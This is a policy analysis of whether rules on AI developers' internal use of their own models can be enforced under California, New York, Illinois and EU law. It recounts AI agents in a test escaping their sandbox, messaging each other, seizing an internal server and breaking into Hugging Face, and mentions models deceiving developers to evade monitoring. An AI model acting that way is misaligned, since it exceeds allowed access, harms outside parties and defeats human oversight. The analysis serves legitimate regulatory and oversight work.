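# Can rules on AI developers' internal use of their own models be enforced?

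## Rules on internal AI use and what enforcing them requires

Internal use of an AI model means use by the company that built it, on the company's own systems, with no access for outside customers. The largest AI developers use their newest models this way before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. The models write software, run experiments and help build their successors. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union cover some of this activity, though not all of them apply yet. These laws are hard to enforce because internal use happens on private computers, and a regulator may never learn that a company has broken a rule, let alone prove it.

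### Where internal use begins and ends

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines "internal deployment" as making a system available exclusively within the organization that develops it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when a tool exists but does no operational work. Training is the computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Testing means running the model to find out what it can do and how it fails. Release makes the model available to people outside the company. Internal use starts when the company relies on the model for work it wants done.

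In practice these activities overlap. An engineer who lets a half-tested model fix real bugs is both testing and using it, and a model that launches training runs for its successor is in use while the successor is in training.

The American state laws carefully draw only one of these lines, the one around deployment. California's statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The statute does not define internal use. The definition of deployment matters because a developer must publish a transparency report on a new model only when it deploys that model, so a model that stays inside the company requires no report.

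### Why anyone regulates it

A public chatbot is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Kwon and Casper write that researchers inside the company often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. The internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and starting training runs.

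According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has set goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first goal. If internal models speed up AI research, decisions that no outsider can examine affect what the public gets later and when. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) identify the full automation of AI research as a challenge the state has yet to meet.

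Much of this evidence comes from executives' own statements. Kwon and Casper can describe the kinds of access that internal models may have, but they cannot measure how common each kind is, because companies choose what to disclose. This lack of data weakens the case for regulation, although companies' control over disclosure is also one reason to regulate.

### The duties now in law

California came first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more demanding bill from the 2024 session, SB 1047, and convened experts to propose a different approach, which resulted in SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the act's approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*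 (2025), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. Each must write and publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control.

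The framework must cover ten topics, two of which involve internal use. The company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. The statute doesn't define "extensively." The company must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

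SB 53 then requires the company to comply with what it has written. The legislature told each company to set a safety standard for internal use rather than setting one itself, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a company that departs from its own standard. A company also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith.

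The law also requires two kinds of report. A company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This covers assessments the company has made, but the obligation to make one comes from its framework. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents listed in the law involve actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. One is a model deceiving its developer to get past controls or monitoring, which counts even if no one is harmed, provided that it materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke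 it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows the Californian model closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), keeps the requirements that a company follow its own framework and provide summaries on internal use, but makes some rules stricter. A company needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to provide the summaries on a schedule other than every three months. It must also report incidents within 72 hours and describe its practices "in detail".

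Illinois added a yearly audit by an independent outside body. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. But the act itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, delays both the audit and the duty to have and follow a framework until 1 January 2028. It sets no later date for the internal-use summaries or the 72-hour incident reports, so those begin when the act takes effect. Throughout 2027, companies will therefore have to give Illinois summaries of their internal risk assessments, though the state will not yet require them to have or follow a framework.

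The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance by other means. Signatories must manage risks that include loss of control, and protect their models against theft by insiders, which includes a model copying itself out. They must report serious incidents to the European AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Code has applied to them since August 2025, and Kodama and Chen, writing in January 2026, say enforcement by the European Commission will start in August 2026.

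It is debatable how far the European rules cover a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a system that a company puts into service for its "own use", with a narrow exemption for systems built solely for scientific research. But the definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act therefore might or might not cover a new model that runs experiments for its developer in the months before release. Even if it does, the detailed report on the model is due only when the model reaches the market. Until then, the main document is the company's general framework.

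| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a safety framework | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | From August 2025 for signatories; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state office accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts; from 1 January 2027 | None |
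| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours; from 1 January 2027 | 2 to 15 days |
| Yearly compliance audit | None | None | From 1 January 2028 | None; outside evaluators test most new models |

### Five conditions of enforceability

A rule is enforceable to the degree that its duty is specific enough that a breach can be identified, and someone with authority over the company can detect a breach, prove it, and impose a sanction that matters to the company.

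A rule is easier to enforce when it is definite enough for a breach to be identified. A promise to take "appropriate care" with new models is hard to break because almost any conduct would qualify, whereas a promise to complete a signed review before a certain kind of use begins is broken on the day that use starts without one. The state laws let companies write their own frameworks, so companies decide how definite their duties are, and every precise promise adds to their legal exposure. Companies can also change their promises. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so the rules staff follow may differ from the published ones for up to a month.

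Critics' main objection to SB 53 is that it does too little to detect violations. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law more favorably, as one that trusts companies to design their own practices but empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The critics have the stronger case on internal use. Kwon and Casper also found no independent verification mechanism in the California and New York laws, and companies write the summaries the state receives, which don't include the underlying test data. What officials may demand beyond those summaries depends on their general legal powers.

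After detecting a violation, the state still has to prove it. An employee's tip may be enough to alert an attorney general that something went wrong. But to win a civil case, the state's lawyers would have to show which model ran, on what dates, with what permissions and under whose supervision, and what the framework required at the time.

How strongly a sanction deters a company depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the chance that the company incurs it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. For a company that thinks it has a one in ten chance of paying the maximum fine, the expected cost is $100,000.

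The states' legal authority is also limited. New York's act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, or where federal law overrides it. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the framework.

A larger fine can make up for poor detection of violations, at least to a point, but not for a duty too vague to break or a company outside the regulator's reach.

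A short list of penalties is therefore weak evidence of whether a rule is enforceable. A rule is unenforceable if a regulator that tried hard to enforce it with its existing powers would still fail. But a rule may also have few penalties in its early years because nobody has enforced it yet. New York's and Illinois's rules cannot produce a case before January 2027, and SB 53 has applied for only eleven months. Or officials may enforce the rule only some of the time, as the police do with speed limits. Most speeding goes unpunished, but drivers still slow down where they expect a camera. A better test of enforceability is to suppose that a breach has happened and work through what would happen next.

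### A running example

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer based in California states in its published framework that no new model will work unattended on its research cluster, the pool of computers on which it runs experiments, until the head of safety signs a risk review. A team that is behind schedule has a new model write and launch experiments on the cluster overnight with nobody watching, and does so for three weeks before the head of safety signs. The review finds nothing alarming. The company has not changed its framework in the meantime, the model has not deceived anyone, and nobody outside the company is harmed.

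The company has still broken the law, because SB 53 makes a company's failure to comply with its own framework a violation whether or not harm follows. The reason for such a rule is that a review done after the risky work has begun cannot prevent anything that goes wrong in the first three weeks. From January 2027, the same conduct would also violate the RAISE Act if the company developed or operated the model partly in New York. In Illinois, it would break no framework duty until 2028. In the EU, the answer would depend on whether a model used for research before its release counts as a general-purpose model.

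The example satisfies two of the five conditions by design, since the promise is definite and California has authority over the company. Detecting the violation is much harder. The three weeks are not a critical safety incident, so the company does not have to file an incident report, and it does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risk review, but SB 53 does not expressly require the summary to include the date the model started work. If the company then states that it followed its framework, it may commit a second violation, though managers who did not know about the team's shortcut could argue that they made the statement in good faith.

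## Which breaches can be seen from outside the company

A breach is observable if it leaves a trace that outsiders can find without the company's help. The trace may be a record on another organization's computers, or the absence of something required, such as a risk report that the company didn't publish by the deadline. Whoever finds the trace still has to connect it to a company and to a rule that the company has broken. But without any trace, an attorney general has little reason to investigate.

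### Why released models are easier to watch

Kwon and Casper argue that outsiders can learn about a released model whether or not its developer cooperates. Users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it, competitors study it, and regulators learn from its release that it exists. Kwon and Casper write that internal use produces no such information, so outsiders know only what the company decides to tell them.

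Officials normally work out whether a law covers an activity, then demand documents, then judge whether the company complied. To decide whether a law covers an internal model, they would need to know how much computing went into training it, what it can do and what staff use it for. But they often cannot demand that information until they have shown that the law applies.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights. But officials can only ask companies they already know about, and the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would have no effect until a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without joining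 the federal program the bill requires it to join, and nobody outside would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

Kwon and Casper compare this bill with SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, and find that regulators would struggle to see internal models under all four. New York does best at identifying the companies. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops or operates a frontier model there, and renew it every two years. This tells the state which companies to watch, but not which models they run. California has no such register. In the EU, companies must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release, so officials may see very little between a company's general policy and an eventual accident.

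Kwon and Casper based this analysis entirely on legal texts. They published it in January 2026, when SB 53 had just taken effect and there were no cases to check it against. Later events suggest that they are right about most internal use but overstate the point for models that can reach the internet.

### Six breaches and the traces they leave

How much an outsider can see depends largely on the kind of breach.

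| Breach | Trace outside the company | Who could notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing publication | A required document is absent | Anyone who looks | As soon as the deadline passes or the model is released |
| Attack on a third party | Records on the victim's systems | The victim | Within days if the victim monitors its systems; identifying the company may take longer |
| Late incident report | The date the report arrives, but not the date the company discovered the incident | The state agency, if it learns the discovery date from someone else | After the report arrives, if ever |
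| False internal-use summary | None, because the summary is confidential | The state agency, if other evidence contradicts it | Months later, or never |
| Skipped risk review | None | Employees | Outsiders learn only from a leak or an investigation |
| Use for a forbidden purpose | None, unless the model touches outside systems | Employees, and occasionally a victim | Outsiders usually learn only from a leak or an investigation |

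Unlike the breaches in the other rows, an attack on a third party may not itself break a frontier AI law. SB 53 punishes a company for departing from its framework, so the attack is evidence that a promised safeguard may have failed or never existed, but someone would still have to find out which.

Outsiders may be unable to see misuse inside a company even when the results are public. Suppose a framework bars staff from letting a model design its successor's training, and they do it anyway. Customers eventually get a better model, but nothing about it shows how much of the design work people did.

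A false summary is nearly as hard to detect, because the state does not receive the test data behind it. An official can check whether the summary arrived on time and whether it contradicts an earlier one, but these checks would not catch a false summary that is consistent with earlier ones.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of what followed, was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. Technically this was testing, not internal use, because nobody at OpenAI was relying on the agents' work. But the prototype was as hidden from the public as a model in internal use would be.

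According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began reaching the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring software and announced it on 16 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous system carried out from start to finish. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its protections bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. The disclosure did not mention the possibility that the attacker had used a developer's own unreleased model.

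When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July about the attack, it hadn't connected the attack to its own systems either, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July OpenAI detected suspicious activity on those systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realized that both companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

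OpenAI staff had seen warning signs long before that. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, tightened its controls and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before agents began getting out again.

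No outsider could have seen any of this at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July the public had a 23-page account from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI, which promised more detail after an internal review. OpenAI disclosed the earlier dates in its technical report on 26 August.

These dates show why a late incident report is hard to spot from outside. It is debatable whether the attack was a critical safety incident under SB 53, since most of the incidents the law lists require death or injury, and there was none. If it was, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it. The deadline was 3 August if the count began on 19 July, or 20 July if it began on 5 July, when responders found the compromised server. In July, an outsider checking whether OpenAI had reported on time would not have known about the earlier date.

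The attack is therefore an exception, though a narrow one, to Kwon and Casper's claim that internal models generate no signals. The agents had to leave the developer's systems to be seen outside them, and they happened to attack a technology company that uses AI to sift its security alerts. Other targets may be less watchful. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits that sued five AI developers in November allege that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The police would have a record of such a report but might not know that an AI system wrote it.

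Many incidents do not become public. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the state says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The larger figure came out only because an attack had become public and prompted an investigation.

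### What the Midas Project found in public documents

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, based its complaint against OpenAI on a comparison of what the company had promised to publish with what it had published, so it needed no victim or inside source.

In May 2026, OpenAI issued its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For every category except harmful manipulation, it describes three tiers of increasing danger. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 14 September that the company had published no risk tier for any of them. The Midas Project counted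 at least three violations of the law.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had published risk evaluations for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but had used its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, a risk that had just been in the news because of July's attack.

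Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by opening the system cards, the safety documents that accompany each release. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish details of its risk assessments with each launch, in a system card or elsewhere. But it says it uses the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and never says outright that it will publish a model's tier. The Midas Project's complaint about the tiers is therefore debatable. The lack of any published loss-of-control assessment is harder for OpenAI to explain, because the framework lists loss of control among the risks the company currently estimates.

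No official finding on the allegation appears to be public. California's Attorney General announced an investigation into OpenAI the same month, but the lawsuit that followed centers on the Hugging Face attack.

The Midas Project has used this method before. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) describes a rule that xAI set for itself in August 2025, before SB 53 applied, not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Outsiders could object because they had both the rule and the score.

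The Midas Project's method of comparing two public documents works poorly for internal use. A company publishes a system card when it launches a model, so a model that never launches may not have one. The documents that would show a skipped review are private.

### Conduct that nobody can call a breach

Even someone who could see everything inside the company might be unable to tell whether it had broken the law, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively", the word that determines when internal use requires a review of the risk assessments. Kwon and Casper note that the statutes do not specify whether it refers to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply they connect it to other systems or how far they rely on its output. A hundred engineers trying a model for an afternoon or one engineer leaving it running for a month might both count.

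Companies also decide which changes to a model matter. Both state laws require a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further every day, giving it new tools and building it into more of its staff's work. By March the model may be able to do far more than it could when it was assessed. If the company's own criteria treat each daily change as minor, it owes no new disclosure until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code has a similar weakness. A provider must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds, but the provider itself judges whether it has such grounds.

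Google had a dispute of this kind over a released product. It had promised in its framework to run new evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026, as Gallagher recounts, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. Outsiders could at least argue about whether the increase was material because the scores were public, but they would have no scores to compare for an internal model.

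OpenAI responded differently that same month, when the Midas Project accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported, and said the safeguards applied only to models able to work independently for long periods. Gallagher writes that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear, and that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships.

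OpenAI's newer framework is vaguest about internal use. For the risk that a model gets around oversight, it applies to models deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, but OpenAI does not say which cases. Gallagher argues that Anthropic kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy and wrote a much thinner document to satisfy SB 53. If that is right, Anthropic could abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking the framework that the law enforces.

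Lawmakers could define these terms, but Kwon and Casper see drawbacks in each approach. A rule could apply once a company relies on a model for important work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This would target the risk well, but officials would depend on the company to tell them when this happened. A limit on the total computing a model uses while running would be easier to verify, but it might catch harmless work and miss dangerous work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

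### The running example from outside

In the running example, a team lets a new model run experiments overnight for three weeks before the head of safety signs the promised review. Nobody outside the company would notice, because the model works only on the company's own cluster and no customer has access to it. The summary sent to the state does not have to include the date the model started work. If the company releases the model months later, its transparency report will describe a model that has a signed review.

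An outsider might learn something if events went slightly differently. If the model had broken into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did, the victim might have detected the break-in but still wouldn't have known about the missing signature. Or if an executive said in an interview that the model had been running experiments since early March, and the company later published a review dated at the end of that month, a careful reader could notice that the experiments began before the date on the review.

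The promise's scope is also unclear, because it covers only a "new" model. If the team had taken a model with a signed review and trained it further on the company's code, it could have called the result an update, and whether that was true would depend on the company's own criteria. If the company had adopted OpenAI's wording instead, the three weeks might not have been a breach at all. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only in some cases and does not require a signed review before a model works unattended.

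## Legal powers to demand information and inspect

Most internal use leaves no trace outside the company, so officials have to get information about it from the company itself. The law can give them four kinds of power. They can require companies to register, which identifies whom to ask and, if the form requires it, which models exist. They can demand documents, such as risk reviews, lists of permissions and records of the jobs a model ran. They can test a model, which shows what it can do and whether its safeguards hold, but not how staff have used it. And they can enter premises, where they can read files the company did not choose to hand over and question employees before they have talked to the company's lawyers.

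Documents matter most for rules on internal use, because a breach such as a skipped review is usually over before anyone asks about it, and its dates can be found only in records.

| Power | What it can reveal about internal use | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies to ask, and sometimes which models exist | Notice of models above a computing threshold | None | Statement every two years naming the company, its owners and contacts |
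| Documents | Dates, permissions, reviews and logs | Article 91 of the AI Act | Summaries and incident reports; the Attorney General's subpoenas | Summaries and incident reports; the state office can add reporting duties |
| Testing a model | Abilities and safeguards | Article 92 | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |
| Entering premises | Unselected records and employees' accounts | Article 75a, for cases about AI systems and premises in the EU | None in SB 53 | None in the RAISE Act |

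### Documents and model access in the EU

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Until 2 August 2026, the Office could ask developers for information but could not compel them to answer. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled in the months before that date to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses.

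The Commission's basic power is to demand documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider must hand over the documentation the act already requires it to keep, plus "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing its compliance. Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, a law-firm note, points out that in competition cases a similar power can mean handing over hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts. Drafts could be valuable because successive versions of a risk review would show when the company began writing it. But the Commission must state the purpose of each request and specify what it wants, so officials need some idea of what they are looking for.

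The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if the Office is investigating a risk of large-scale harm in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, allows the Commission to demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the company gives its own employees. Evaluators who could use only the public interface would not be testing the version that staff use. The Commission may also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

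The same regulation gives the Commission five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of about ten years, which helps with breaches discovered late. In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. The regulation gives the example of keeping a model off the market but does not specify whether the Commission could order a company to stop using a model internally.

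Before using these powers, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. Under Article 92, a dialogue before a model evaluation covers internal testing, internal safeguards and other internal procedures, so it could deal directly with internal use. The company chooses what to disclose in the dialogue, but the Office can follow up with a formal demand. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and may turn to its formal powers if those do not settle its concerns.

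A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt the Office to act by issuing a "qualified alert" about a model's systemic risks, which gives the Office grounds for an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its work. But its members work outside the companies, so an alert about a model used only inside the company that developed it would probably depend on a leak or an accident.

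The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that more than 30 companies received them. In May, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) had asked whether the Office would use such requests routinely or only in emergencies. Sending them to that many companies looks like routine supervision.

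Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after agents from both companies had broken into outside organizations. Both companies had already voluntarily given the Office documents, which it had found insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission asked about security, outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

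Constantin also reports that lawyers think the act's research exemption covers testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, likewise reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when models escape a test. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask only for information relevant to compliance with the act, so a company could refuse to answer questions about an activity that the act does not cover.

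If the lawyers are right, the exemption protects testing better than it protects internal use. It covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Kwon and Casper read this as the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. On that reading, the exemption ends when staff start to rely on the model. They also cite recital 97 of the act, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models would meet this test, because companies give them tools and connect them to company infrastructure. But a recital only explains a law and is not binding, so a developer could contest this.

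### Whether the AI Office can inspect a model developer

As worded, the act also lets officials enter a model developer's offices in cases about AI systems, but not to check the duties that apply to general-purpose models. A system here means the tool or product that a company builds around a model. Summaries of the act often leave it unclear whether officials have this power.

In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to add Article 75a, which gives the AI Office power to inspect. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and files, and order a company to retain data. But the Office may inspect only to carry out "the tasks assigned to it under this Section", and its tasks in that section concern AI systems. A separate section, which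 includes Articles 91 and 92, covers model providers and contains no power of entry.

Orrick's note, written before the amendment, described the same limit. Other accounts are less clear. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* described a draft that gave officials access to the premises, documents, employees and data of "AI operators". The act defines operators to include companies that develop general-purpose models, so that description seems to cover them. The limit comes from the tasks for which officials may inspect, and a short summary can easily omit it.

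The line is harder to apply to a company that builds both the model and the system. Under *Art. 75 AI Act Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, the AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, including the developer's own use of them. An agent that a company builds from its own model to run its own experiments fits this description if the company puts it into service in the EU.

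The Office would still need to suspect that the agent broke a rule that applies to systems, and few such rules exist. The act's main requirements for systems cover a list of high-risk uses that includes hiring but not running machine-learning experiments. Wilson Sonsini notes that the EU has postponed these requirements to December 2027 or later. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, which matter most for internal use, apply to models rather than systems.

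Officials might have a way around this. Article 75a lets them use what they collect only for the purposes of the act, which include enforcing the duties on models. If they lawfully entered an office to investigate a suspect system, they could perhaps use the records they found in a case about the model. The developer would surely argue that the inspection was a pretext. The power has existed for only a few months, and the wording leaves room for both arguments.

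### The AI Office's staff

In July The Next Web reported that 36 people worked in the safety unit of the European Commission's AI Office, which evaluates the most advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, put the unit's staff at more than 40, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027.

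That is about two people for each of the 30-odd companies that received requests. The staff could probably read every reply, but an evaluation with employee-level access needs specialists. Christoph writes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

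### What American officials can demand

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, but the law does not empower it to demand the test results behind a summary, try out a model or visit a company.

The power to investigate belongs to the Attorney General and comes from older, general law. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents and witnesses on matters within their authority and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. They don't first have to show that anyone broke the law. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to check that a company is complying, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant. California's courts apply a similar test.

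A subpoena could therefore reach nearly any record of internal use that is relevant to a company's framework. The Attorney General has already subpoenaed OpenAI in the investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack. But SB 53 doesn't set up regular checks, so a company whose models have caused no visible trouble has little reason to expect a subpoena.

New York will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's bill, the office can penalize a company only for registration violations, which are late or false statements and unpaid fees. The attorney general has to sue over any other violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", which is accurate about rulemaking but overstates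 its enforcement power.

The bill also contains no express power to examine a company's records, test its models, enter its offices or issue subpoenas. The department examines banks and insurers under other statutes, but the RAISE Act is part of the general business law and does not extend those examinations to AI developers.

The registration statement must give the company's names, addresses and major owners, and three contacts, one of whom must receive official inquiries. It need not list any models, but it must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office can adopt further reporting rules that promote safety and transparency. The office could therefore require each company to list the models its staff use and the date they began using each one. A company might challenge such a rule as going beyond the act, but the act's wording gives the office a good argument.

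Illinois will depend more on its yearly outside audits.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go further than any of the state laws because it includes the power to demand code, training data and weights. It directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which can appear before a model is released. The bill covers anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which, according to Kwon and Casper, arguably includes a company that builds a model only to automate its own research. If so, officials could test a model that no customer had ever used, provided they knew it existed.

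### The circularity objection

Kwon and Casper object that powers like these are circular, because officials must already know that a model exists, and that the law covers it, before they can ask about it. The objection is weak for companies, because the main duties in the state laws apply only to large frontier developers, few of which are obscure. The AI Office found more than 30 providers to write to. New York's register will mostly confirm what officials could have learned from news reports, though it could help them identify a company that trains a large model for its own use and sells nothing.

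Regulators may not know what to ask about, and this problem is more serious for models because a well-known company may have several that nobody outside it has heard of. The usual answer is to require companies to report without being asked, as the state laws do with internal-use summaries, but those summaries may omit a model that nobody assessed.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for systemic risk, currently 10^25 operations. The duty applies to individual models and can arise before training ends. However, the act may not apply to a model its developer never intends to release.

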